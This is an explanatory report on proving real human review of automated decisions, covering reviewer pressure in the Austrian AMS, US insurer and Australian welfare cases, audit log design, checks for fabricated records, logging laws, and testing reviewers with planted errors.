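A form that officers fill in only when they disagree changes how sure they have to be before they reject a flag. Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability p that a flag is wrong. Confirming a wrong flag costs her C minutes of trouble on average, and rejecting a correct one costs her R minutes. Rejecting any flag also takes k minutes of extra paperwork. If she considers only her own time, she will reject the flag when

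p > (R + k) / (C + R)

If either mistake takes up 30 minutes of her time and there is no form, she rejects a flag once she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If she must fill in a 15-minute form to reject a flag, that threshold rises to 75%. If nobody checks confirmed flags either, so that confirming a wrong one also takes up only ten minutes on average, the threshold rises above 100%, and she would lose time by rejecting even a flag she knows is wrong.

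Real officers also care about the tenant and about doing their job well, so they will still reject some flags. But the calculation shows why a claimant should ask for the form and find out how long it takes to fill in. If the override rate fell when the city introduced the form, and neither the software nor the cases had changed, the form is the likely reason.

Reasons for disagreeing can also be hard to write down. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an interviewer who thinks a job candidate lacks leadership qualities, although an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on the cover letter. Her judgment rests on experience and is harder to explain than a number, so she may begin to doubt it. If she must also justify disagreeing in writing, but can accept the 9 without writing anything, she has another reason to accept it.

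Some rules make it harder to change an automated decision in one direction than in the other. Such a rule can protect the applicant, for example by requiring an officer to give reasons for turning an approval into a refusal. It is more suspicious if it makes only changes in the applicant's favour harder.

### The Austrian job centre algorithm

Austrian courts spent five years on a case that depended largely on what instructions and training can prove. The public employment service, the AMS, had developed a tool called AMAS to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into groups with high, medium and low prospects. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), the score was based on factors such as age, gender, education, health and career history, but not on motivation, debts or housing. From January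 2021, advisers would have to use the score, discuss it with the jobseeker and then make the final decision.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the tool from the start of 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers. But it objected that the guidelines did not bind the AMS, so nobody could review whether it followed them. It also objected that advisers might still rely on the score alone in some cases.

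The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It considered the guidelines binding and clear, because they required advisers to discuss the score in an interview, record any disagreement by the jobseeker and decide for themselves. The AMS had also instructed and trained its staff not to adopt the score uncritically. The authority had argued that shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely anyway. The court did not investigate this, because it treated misuse by staff as a separate question from whether the system was lawful. On that reasoning, evidence that staff ignored a written rule would be irrelevant, which would make the rule almost impossible to challenge.

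The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set this judgment aside in December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. It accepted that the instructions and training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score. But the score could still be decisive, in which case calculating it would itself be an automated decision. The lower court had not established what other factors advisers were to consider, how much weight those factors would carry, or how advisers were to use the score. The lower court now had to hold a hearing and let both sides add facts. The Amsterdam court of appeal had likewise wanted more from Uber than a description of its internal protocol.

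On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. It still relied heavily on instructions and training, but examined them in much more detail than before. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* quotes the court's finding that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score. A duty to deviate is better evidence of real review than permission, because an adviser who knowingly leaves a mistake uncorrected is then breaking a rule.

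The training covered facts that AMAS missed, including details of people's qualifications, since it distinguished only three levels of education. Advisers could see an explanation of each score and ask a designated colleague to check it, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Offices also tracked those corrections so that managers could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the scores. In the Polish job centres, a similar record of every change had discouraged staff from making changes.

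The weakest part of the court's reasoning is its finding that there were no indications advisers would treat the score as decisive despite all this. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, and the AMS had used the tool only in a voluntary pilot, so no one had seen how advisers would behave once it became compulsory. Pilot figures on how often advisers corrected scores would have helped, but they may no longer exist. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020.

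The ruling is therefore more useful to an organisation about to introduce a tool than to one that has used it for years and could produce figures. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, which left the authority only an extraordinary one. The AMS has said it will not revive the tool.

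### What three American insurers told their reviewers

Organisations write official guidelines knowing that a court may read them, but their staff can be more candid in emails and minutes. In May 2023 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began asking for both from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, a programme of private health plans that mainly serves older Americans. It was investigating how the insurers decided whether to approve care in advance, especially "post-acute" stays in nursing facilities and specialised hospitals after an illness or injury.

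*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages. The subcommittee asked for denial rates by type of facility, the number of requests each reviewer handled, training materials, and the procedures for evaluating and promoting reviewers.

UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its overall denial rate rose only slightly, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone who looked at that rate alone would have missed the increase in post-acute refusals.

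In spring 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that would approve some requests automatically and send the rest to staff. In tests, reviews became faster and denials more frequent. According to the committee's minutes, denials rose because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. That explanation may be correct, but faster reviews and more denials could also mean that reviewers had begun to defer to the software. The minutes don't establish which explanation is right, but they do prove that the company knew about the increase in denials before it approved the model.

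The committee also discussed a second tool, which pointed reviewers to relevant evidence and saved six to ten minutes per request. When members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse had to verify the evidence. That safeguard would be weaker if the company raised reviewers' caseloads to match the time saved, because they would have less time to verify the evidence for each request.

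At CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, an email from January 2022 comes closer to showing pressure. A senior employee had listed the share of requests that staff referred to doctors among the year's goals. The employee's boss replied that the company wanted to reduce only "unnecessary" referrals but, in the subcommittee's reading, also implied that the company would measure success by doctors' denial rates. Although nobody told the doctors to refuse care, approving a request could make the referral look unnecessary.

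CVS had also forecast in 2019 that its Medicare reviewers would receive 16% more requests for certain procedures while the number of reviewers fell by 9%. Each reviewer would then have about 28% more requests to handle, unless software took over some of the work.

Humana's documents are mainly about training. At a session in June 2020, seven reviewers voted four to three to refuse a patient a stay in a long-term acute care hospital, the most expensive kind of post-acute care. In late 2021 the company gave each of two such cases to more than 120 reviewers, and the correct answer both times was to refuse. One presentation emphasised that these hospitals were a "high cost intervention". According to a 2023 script for new doctors, the vast majority of requests would not meet the criteria.

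The subcommittee links the 2021 sessions to a 54% rise in Humana's denial rate for these hospitals between 2020 and 2022. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the rate had dropped in 2020, when Humana suspended some approval requirements during the pandemic, and the 2022 rate was only 7% higher than in 2019. Some of Humana's other training cases ended in approval, and the subcommittee did not establish how far the company used software to refuse care.

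The insurers disputed some of the subcommittee's interpretations. One UnitedHealthcare presentation suggested that staff used nH Predict, the tool in the Lokken lawsuit, to determine where patients should go after hospital. The company replied that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided on admissions. CVS said its software could not issue final denials, and that it did not direct reviewers to read the software's notes or base their decisions on them. But reviewers could see the software's recommendations and may have deferred to them. Humana said its training sessions promoted "accuracy and consistency".

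### The missing discretion in Australia

Instructions and software can also leave out a choice that the law requires someone to make. Australian jobseekers can lose their payments if they miss appointments or do not complete other compulsory activities. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that a 2022 law required a human decision-maker to consider a person's circumstances before deciding whether to change their payments. But iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the government did not update its "predominantly automated" system to match, and wrongful decisions continued for more than two years.

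In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reported on an investigation into these cancellations. The Ombudsman found that cancellations under the amended provision, section 42AF(2) of the social security administration law, were not lawful, as Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* summarises. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits* reports that 1,009 people were affected. That figure includes 45 people whose payments the system cancelled under a different section.

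The employment department accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025). InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department had failed to develop a safeguard that legislation required for automated technologies.

Override rates and review times help little in a case like this, because the process had no proper step for making the decision that the law required. A claimant can look for the same gap by comparing dates. If a law gave reviewers more discretion in 2022 and their manual dates from 2020, the organisation should explain how the reviewers learned of the change and where in the process they could use their new discretion.

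### Telling guidance from pressure

Organisations have good reasons to instruct their reviewers and check their work. When Humana's reviewers split four to three, the patient's care would have depended on which reviewer received the request. Reviewers also have biases, and quality checks can catch those who are careless or favour people they know. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that reviewers' discretion may be limited and that it is sometimes undesirable for them to add information, particularly sensitive data.

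An instruction is therefore suspicious if it specifies which answer to give instead of which facts matter, but not just because it limits what reviewers may do. In one of the Dutch regulator's examples, a company that assesses claims for insurers instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, an instruction they could follow without reading any claims.

| Evidence | Suggests guidance | Suggests pressure |
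|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Describe facts that would justify either result | State how often reviewers should reach a result |
| Written reasons | Required for both results, or for changes that would harm the person | Required only for changes in the person's favour |
| Quality checks | Cover confirmed and rejected outputs | Cover only rejected outputs |
| Targets | Reward decisions that an independent reviewer finds correct | Reward agreement with the software, or refusals |
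| Practice cases | Include wrong outputs | Always end with the software being right |
| Mistakes | Have similar consequences in both directions | Have consequences only for reviewers who disagreed |

Some items in the right-hand column can have an innocent explanation. Humana's script would be fair guidance if most requests for these hospitals failed the criteria. Even then, new doctors who expect to refuse requests may look less carefully for the exceptions. Humana could cite the results of independent appeals to support the script.

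The effects of an instruction can also help show whether it improved reviewers' judgment or discouraged them from disagreeing with the software. If training makes reviewers more consistent and accurate, they should agree with each other more often, and fewer of their decisions should be overturned on appeal. If the override rate drops from 10% to 1% after a course while the share of appeals that succeed doubles, the course has probably taught reviewers to stop disagreeing with the software. Before drawing that conclusion, the organisation would have to rule out a change in the software or in the kind of people who appeal.

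Managers do not write down all their instructions. A team leader who remarks at a meeting that rejected flags make work for everyone may leave no written record. An investigator should therefore interview several reviewers separately and ask each what would happen if they rejected 20 flags in a week.

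## Audit logs and case records

A reviewer may honestly tell an investigator that she reads every file and still be wrong about a particular one. A log can help establish whether she read it, but only if the organisation recorded more than the word "confirmed".

### What the log should contain

| Entry | Why an examiner needs it |
|---|---|
| Case number, reviewer's user number, and a sequence number assigned by the system | Identifies the account that acted, and reveals missing or inserted entries |
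| Software version, and the output exactly as the screen displayed it | A newer version may score the same claim differently, so running it again won't show what the reviewer saw |
| Each document opened, with the times of opening and closing | Shows whether she had the relevant facts in front of her |
| Her provisional view, if she recorded one before seeing the output | Shows whether the output changed her mind |
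| Final decision and its time | Fixes the end of the review |
| Reasons, and who or what drafted them | Allows a comparison with the documents she opened |
| Later changes, with the old text, the new text, the author and the time | Separates the original record from additions |

General descriptions of the review process can't replace these entries. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. It asks for a named reviewer, her authority to decide, what prompts her to intervene, whom she can escalate to, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

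### Two confirmed flags, line by line

In this invented log, officer 17 confirms two fraud flags on 12 May. The first entry reads:

| Time | Claim A |
|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Officer 17 opens the file; score hidden |
| 09:02:16 | Opens the claim form (3 pages) |
| 09:04:41 | Opens the bank statements (4 pages) |
| 09:08:05 | Records provisional view: "undeclared wages" |
| 09:08:07 | System (version 4.2) displays score 0.81, "income mismatch" |
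| 09:08:52 | Opens the employer's letter |
| 09:13:04 | Confirms the flag, with reasons: "Form says no work since January. Bakery paid €640 on 3 March and 2 April. Letter confirms the hours." |

The first line shows that the officer began without the score, although she knew the software had flagged the claim. She then had the form open for nearly two and a half minutes and the bank statements for almost three and a half, which is long enough to read them. She recorded her view before the system displayed the score, so the score can't have caused it. After seeing that the software agreed with her, she still opened another document. Her reasons include two dates and an amount that were not in the software's output.

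All of this is consistent with a real review. It doesn't prove that her decision was right, and the log has no sign that anyone asked the claimant about the payments.

The second entry is shorter:

| Time | Claim B |
|---|---|
| 14:31:07 | Officer 17 opens the file; system (version 4.2) displays score 0.77, "address missing" |
| 14:31:09 | Confirms the flag |
| 14:31:09 | Saves reasons: "After careful consideration of all documents, I find the claim inconsistent." |
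| 14:31:10 | Opens the next file |
| 4 June, 16:20:33 | User 03 (team leader) adds: "Claimant telephoned on 12 May, no reply." |

The same officer handled both claims, so her training and authority were the same. This time she saw the score at once, confirmed the flag two seconds later, and was in another file one second after that. She can't have typed the 11-word text within the second in which she confirmed the flag, so it came from a template or from software. The text refers to "all documents", but she had opened none.

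The claimant complained on 2 June, two days before the team leader's addition. The call may have happened, and the telephone system should have a record of it. But the team leader did not review the claim, and the officer would have learned nothing about the address from an unanswered call.

Before concluding that nobody read the file, an examiner should search for earlier sessions under the same claim number.

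### Checks for fabricated or copied records

An examiner with a log covering several months can run checks that two entries don't allow.

An examiner can start by looking for gaps in the sequence numbers. If the numbers jump from 88,409 to 88,412, two entries are missing, perhaps because someone deleted them or the system failed to save them. An entry dated 12 May but numbered among those of 3 June was probably written in June. The times of entries can also reveal problems. One account may be active in two offices at once, which suggests a shared password, or it may confirm flags on a day when the staff rota shows its owner on leave. If two servers' clocks differ by a few minutes, they can produce false overlaps, so the examiner should check the clocks first.

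Bulk approvals often appear as many decisions with the same time stamp, because the reviewer ticked "select all". A script is harder to spot because it may confirm flags at separate times, such as one every four seconds for an hour. People work at less regular intervals, because files differ in length and colleagues interrupt them.

Identical reasons are easy to count but harder to interpret. If 300 people's documents expired, 300 nearly identical reasons may be correct. A better test is whether a written reason would also fit another file with the same kind of flag. "I find the claim inconsistent" would fit any such file, so it is no evidence that the officer read this one. A reason that cites the bakery's two payments would fit only Claim A.

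The examiner should also check whether reviewers left relevant records unopened. For example, if the city keeps a list of protected addresses, and officers opened it in only six of 200 cases flagged for a missing address, they confirmed most of those flags without checking whether the address was protected. Counting every unopened document would be unfair, since a reviewer may need only one page.

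Finally, the examiner can compare the notes in cases that drew a complaint with the notes in cases that didn't. If they average 90 words in the first group and ten in the second, and staff added most of the extra words after the complaints arrived, they were writing with the dispute in mind. An officer may honestly write down what she remembers, but the entry should show the date she wrote it.

Each of these patterns can have an innocent cause. The examiner's case is much stronger if a record outside the reviewers' control, such as a telephone bill or the building's door log, contradicts the entry.

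### Protecting the log from alteration

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows that a log isn't reliable just because a computer produced it. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, relying on accounts from its Horizon computer system. In 2019 the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could insert or change branch transactions without the branch knowing. Anyone relying on a log should therefore ask who was technically able to edit it, including the supplier's administrators.

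The usual protection is a log to which the system can only add entries, so that staff correct a mistake by writing a new entry and leaving the old one in place. The system can also chain the entries together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the latest entry, hₙ₋₁ is the code stored with the entry before it, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if even one character of the text changes. If someone rewrites entry 50, its code and every later code no longer match.

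An organisation that controls the whole log could change an entry and then recalculate every code. To prevent this, it can send the latest code to an outsider every day. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a qualified electronic time stamp, issued by an approved provider, gives the correct date and time and that the data have not changed since. This protects an organisation against the accusation that it rewrote its log after a complaint, but it does not show that an entry was true when the officer wrote it.

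Retention periods matter because disputes start late and last long. An outside reviewer decided Nick van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna seven months after his blood test. An insurer that deleted its logs after six months might by then have been unable to show what its doctor had looked at. American federal courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit therefore carries little legal risk there, but it may leave the organisation without evidence of a real review.

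### Reasons written by software

Written reasons used to be fairly good evidence that an officer had reviewed a case, because it was hard to write a specific paragraph without reading the file. A language model can now draft one in seconds from the claimant's documents, including details such as the bakery and the €640, even if no officer has seen them.

Specific reasons can lose much of their value as evidence of review when software drafts them. For example, if officers who read a file give specific reasons 90% of the time and officers who don't read it do so 5% of the time, a judge who starts out undecided could be about 95% sure that someone had read a file with specific reasons (0.90 / 0.95). If software drafts all the reasons, and 90% are specific in both groups, she would remain at 50% after reading the same reasons.

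The draft may also contain a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. A model given a file and told to explain a confirmed flag will search the file for something that supports the flag.

In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, found that an immigration agent had given ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asked it to compile the narrative for a report. She learned this from body camera footage. She wrote that using ChatGPT this way undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports were inaccurate. Few offices film their reviewers, so the city would need some other record of how their reasons were written.

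California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first draft of a report written with AI for as long as they keep the final report, and to record who used the software. The officer must also sign to verify the contents. The signature adds little if officers sign without reading, but the draft can be compared with the final report. A Florida House bill, *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), would have required insurers to document the basis for each claim denial, including "any information provided by an artificial intelligence system", but it never became law.

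For the tenant's case, the city should store the model's version, its instructions, the documents it received, the first draft and the officer's edits. Better still, the officer could type two lines of her own before the draft appears. If she dictates her reasons and software only tidies the grammar, her notes remain good evidence, as long as the city doesn't delete them.

An unchanged draft is as ambiguous as a flag that nobody rejected, but mistakes left in a draft can also be evidence. If the officer signed a draft that shows €460 where the bank statement shows €640, she may not have compared the two. One missed figure proves little, since careful people also overlook swapped digits, but twenty glaring errors in a month would be hard to explain.

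### The AI Act's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but it does not generally require the logs to cover the human reviewer. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, the logs must also include the start and end of each use, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act sets no such minimum for benefit, credit or recruitment software. A city could arguably comply with Article 12 and still have no record of whether an officer opened a tenant's file.

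Article 19, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. If a city's logs are on a supplier's servers, its contract should guarantee access to them.

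None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for systems built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Until the relevant rules apply, a claimant in the EU has to rely mainly on the accountability principle.

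### California's regulations

California's regulations on automated employment decisions, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Proskauer's *California's New AI Employment Regulations Are Set to Go Into Effect* (2025) notes that this covers data about individual applicants and data reflecting employment decisions or outcomes. A rejected applicant could therefore expect the employer to have the score and the result, but not necessarily a record of which documents the recruiter opened.

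California's privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, but Morrison Foerster's *CCPA Regulations on Cybersecurity Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that many of the main duties are not enforceable until 2027 or later. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions, meaning that a business uses its output without human involvement. Under the definition quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, the human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

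Critics objected that companies could escape the rules with minimal human involvement. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage" and that analysing an output includes devoting the necessary time to it. The agency also said a reviewer need not analyse "all" information, which supports the examiner's approach of looking for the document that mattered.

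But neither reply creates a duty to record the review. Businesses that use automated decision technology for significant decisions must assess the risks and, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, keep the assessment for at least five years or as long as the processing continues. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency removed a proposed duty to identify certain policies, procedures and training in that assessment, along with language on evaluating the need for human involvement. A business that claims its staff make the decisions is outside the rules on automated decisions, so it may have the fewest records when someone disputes that claim.

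### What American insurers must document

*7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists seven new laws on insurers' use of AI. Most restrict who or what may refuse care, but few require a detailed record of the clinician's review. The table below compares the main record-keeping and disclosure rules with two bills that would have gone further.

| State | What the insurer must record or disclose | Status on 5 December 2026 |
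|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Internal records identifying the medical director who refused a treatment request | In force |
| Washington | The responsible clinician's credentials and specialty, in each refusal notice | In force since 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa | Written attestation of the reviewer's qualifications, for the doctor who requested the treatment | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama | Annual certification about the AI; an attestation can satisfy the main duties | In force since 1 October 2026 |
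| Colorado | Documentation, audit logs and records of how the insurer governs its model | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Pennsylvania (bill) | The clinician's documented assessment | In a Senate committee in October 2026 |
| Florida (bill) | The reviewer's name, the time of the decision and its basis | Failed in March 2026 |

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each claim denial individually if the insurer considers the treatment medically unnecessary. For treatment requests, ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that the state dropped the requirement for the director to sign the refusal. Losing the signature matters little as evidence, because insurers must still keep records of who was responsible.

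The disclosures in Washington and Iowa have a similar limit, because a clinician's credentials are no evidence that the clinician opened the file. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) gives patients the clinician's specialty, so someone with a heart condition can find out that a dermatologist oversaw the refusal. It also makes insurers report what share of their refusals involved AI, and lets the insurance commissioner audit their policies for using it. In Iowa, only the doctor who requested the treatment receives the attestation, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

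Alabama requires the least evidence. *SB63* (Alabama Legislature, 2026) requires a clinician to make every decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. But a company representative who has not looked at any case records can satisfy this and the law's other main requirements by signing an attestation "based on reasonable reliance upon internal policies, procedures, and third-party vendors".

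Colorado's law may be more useful to claimants. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) requires insurers to ensure their AI systems keep audit logs "to demonstrate compliance with this section". The same section forbids denying care as medically unnecessary based on the AI's output alone, without review and approval by a competent professional. A claimant could argue that the logs must therefore cover the professional's review. An insurer could reply that the duty concerns logs produced by the AI system, which may not record what a doctor does in another program. The law doesn't specify what a log must contain or how long the insurer must keep it.

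Florida's bill, the most specific, would have required the reviewer to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the software, and the insurer to record the date and time of the decision. It died in committee on 13 March (Florida Senate, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026). *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (Dankwa, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania bill that would require a clinician to examine the patient's records and document the assessment before any determination. LegiScan's *PA HB1925* page lists it as pending in a Senate committee from 14 October, weeks before the two-year session ended.

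### Objections to logging reviewers

A log that records every page a reviewer opens and every second they spend on it is also a detailed record of an employee's working day. Data protection law allows an employer to collect only the data it needs. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), a case about a company that read an employee's messages, the European Court of Human Rights held that courts must consider whether the employer gave notice of the monitoring and whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

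The city could reply that its log covers only work on claimants' files, and that it tells officers what the log contains. It doesn't need keystrokes, webcam pictures or private messages. It can also store user numbers and let only examiners match them to names. Florida's bill would have made a similar compromise by keeping the reviewer's name in the insurer's records and putting only an identifier in the letter to the claimant.

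Keeping detailed records only on randomly chosen days would be less intrusive and enough to study how officers usually work, but it would probably leave the tenant without evidence about her own file. A reasonable compromise is to record the basic entries for every decision with serious consequences and keep a much shorter log for reminder letters.

Employees and unions may be more worried about what managers do with the data. A log introduced to prove careful review can be used to discipline slow staff. It can also discourage corrections, as in the Polish job centres. Better security would not solve this problem. The employer would have to agree not to use individual review times for targets or discipline, except where it suspects fabrication. In Germany, works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, have a legal say over technology that can monitor staff, so they can insist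 on such terms.

The log can also help reviewers. If a manager gives an officer 400 flags in a day and later blames her for missing a tenant's protected address, the log is her best evidence that nobody could have read them all.

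## Testing reviewers with planted errors and blind review

A complete log can show that an officer had the right document open for three minutes, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake in it. Testing that requires planting a mistake for her to find, or comparing her decisions with those of people who never saw the software's output.

### Planting errors and counting the catches

The tester prepares cases in which the software's output is wrong and the right answer is known, puts them in the reviewers' normal queue, and counts how many errors the reviewers correct. If they correct 150 of 200 planted errors, their detection rate is 75%.

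Another 200 errors would give a slightly different figure by chance. The usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

where d is the measured detection rate and n is the number of planted errors. For 150 out of 200, the margin is 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 69% and 81%. An office that planted 20 errors and saw officers catch 15 would report the same 75%, but with a margin of 19 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors. The formula is rough for small tests, and a method better suited to them gives a range of 53% to 89% for 15 out of 20. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, so 200 copies of one mistake reveal less than the margin suggests.

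A test can measure an office's overall performance precisely but give only a rough estimate for each officer. If ten officers each receive 20 of the 200 planted errors, one who catches 12 and one who catches 17 may be equally good.

The tester also needs flags that are known to be correct, because an officer who rejects every flag will catch every planted error. Officers who reject 75% of the wrong flags can tell wrong flags from correct ones if they reject only 5% of the correct ones, but mostly can't if they reject 70% of them.

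A good result can help the organisation explain a low override rate. If officers catch 75% of planted errors but change only 0.8% of real flags, the formula for override rates implies that only about 1% of the real flags were wrong. This estimate holds only if real mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests repeating these tests regularly and planting misleading data as well as misleading outputs. The British regulator, the ICO, is more tentative. Its *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, lists mystery shopping under "Options to consider", not among the ways to meet its expectations. The description of mystery shopping is also muddled, because it refers to giving reviewers misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". In a useful test, the tester gives reviewers a wrong output first and then checks whether they disagree.

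According to the same page, organisations that use reviewers to test a system's accuracy should document the sample size, target accuracy rate and acceptable tolerance. A test of the reviewers themselves needs a similar plan, set in advance, because an organisation that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one its reviewers have already met.

### Realistic errors that harm nobody

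The best models for planted errors are mistakes the software has already made, which a tester can find in successful appeals and random rechecks. Each test file must contain whatever a competent officer would need to spot the problem. If nothing in the file or the linked records could reveal a protected address, an officer's failure to catch the error is poor evidence of a careless review.

The planted errors should also vary in kind. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens full of letters for a target that was usually absent. People tend to miss rare targets, and planting extra ones helped. But when there were two possible targets, a T and an O, the benefit for each depended on how often the experimenters had planted that letter. An office that plants only empty address fields may therefore train its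 officers to find those, and its detection rate may not hold for other mistakes. Because testing can improve performance, the rate may also overstate how well officers did before the tests began.

Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Keeping the tests completely secret can weaken the employer's position in a dispute with staff. A commentary on Mondaq describes a Belgian employee who lost her job after several bad reports from mystery shoppers. Under Belgian case law, an employer can use such reports as evidence of an employee's failings only if the method is objective, and may be unable to use them if it has ignored data protection law.

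A test file also has to seem real to an officer who checks it carefully. The officer may phone the claimant or look for her in another database. If the number is dead and the claimant appears nowhere else, the officer will realise that the case is a test, and the tester will lose evidence about the officers who check. Someone therefore has to answer the phone, and the invented claimant needs a record in every system that officers use.

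A wrong decision can't harm an invented claimant, but the system might still send letters or money in her name. A mark hidden from reviewers should block both, and someone should compare the list of planted cases with the day's decisions. Planting a false score in a real person's file is riskier, because an officer who misses it could stop that person's benefit. The tester would have to hold back the decision until an officer had decided the case again with the correct score. Planted cases should also be left out of the override rate and any data used to retrain the software.

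### Fake guns in real luggage

Many airports already test their staff this way. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the fake image, so the test doesn't let a real weapon through. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose results fall below a threshold.

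Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. The system added a fake item to 2.9% of bags. In the first six months, 93 tests per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. By the last six months, the same reliability required 189 tests per screener, because detection rates had risen and scores had become more alike.

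The researchers accept 0.7 for a first impression, but recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the person tested, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average. At the airport's rate, a benefits officer who reviews 20 files a day would see about 130 planted errors a year. If the airport's figures carried over to her work, a year of testing would be enough to give her manager a first impression, but not to justify disciplining her.

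The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of the items in these covert tests, and those who did well on the projected images tended to do well here too. But they detected a higher share of the projected images. This may be partly because some of those images look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found visible flaws in 24% of them. An office whose staff catch 90% of planted errors should likewise not assume they catch 90% of real ones.

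These screeners searched the images without software recommending an answer. The airport's results are good evidence that planted errors can measure performance, but they don't show how often people overrule a machine.

### Blind review, hidden outputs and mixed queues

The random recheck of real cases that estimates the software's error rate also serves as a blind review of the first officers' decisions, if the sample includes both rejected and confirmed flags. Hiding the first decision from the second officer matters as much as hiding the score. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which wrong advice reduced people's accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

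If the first officers rejected two of 200 flags and the second officer would have rejected 30, the first officers may have deferred to the software. If a third officer who decides the same files also rejects about 30, ordinary disagreement over borderline cases is a poor explanation for the gap, because it should make some officers stricter and others more lenient.

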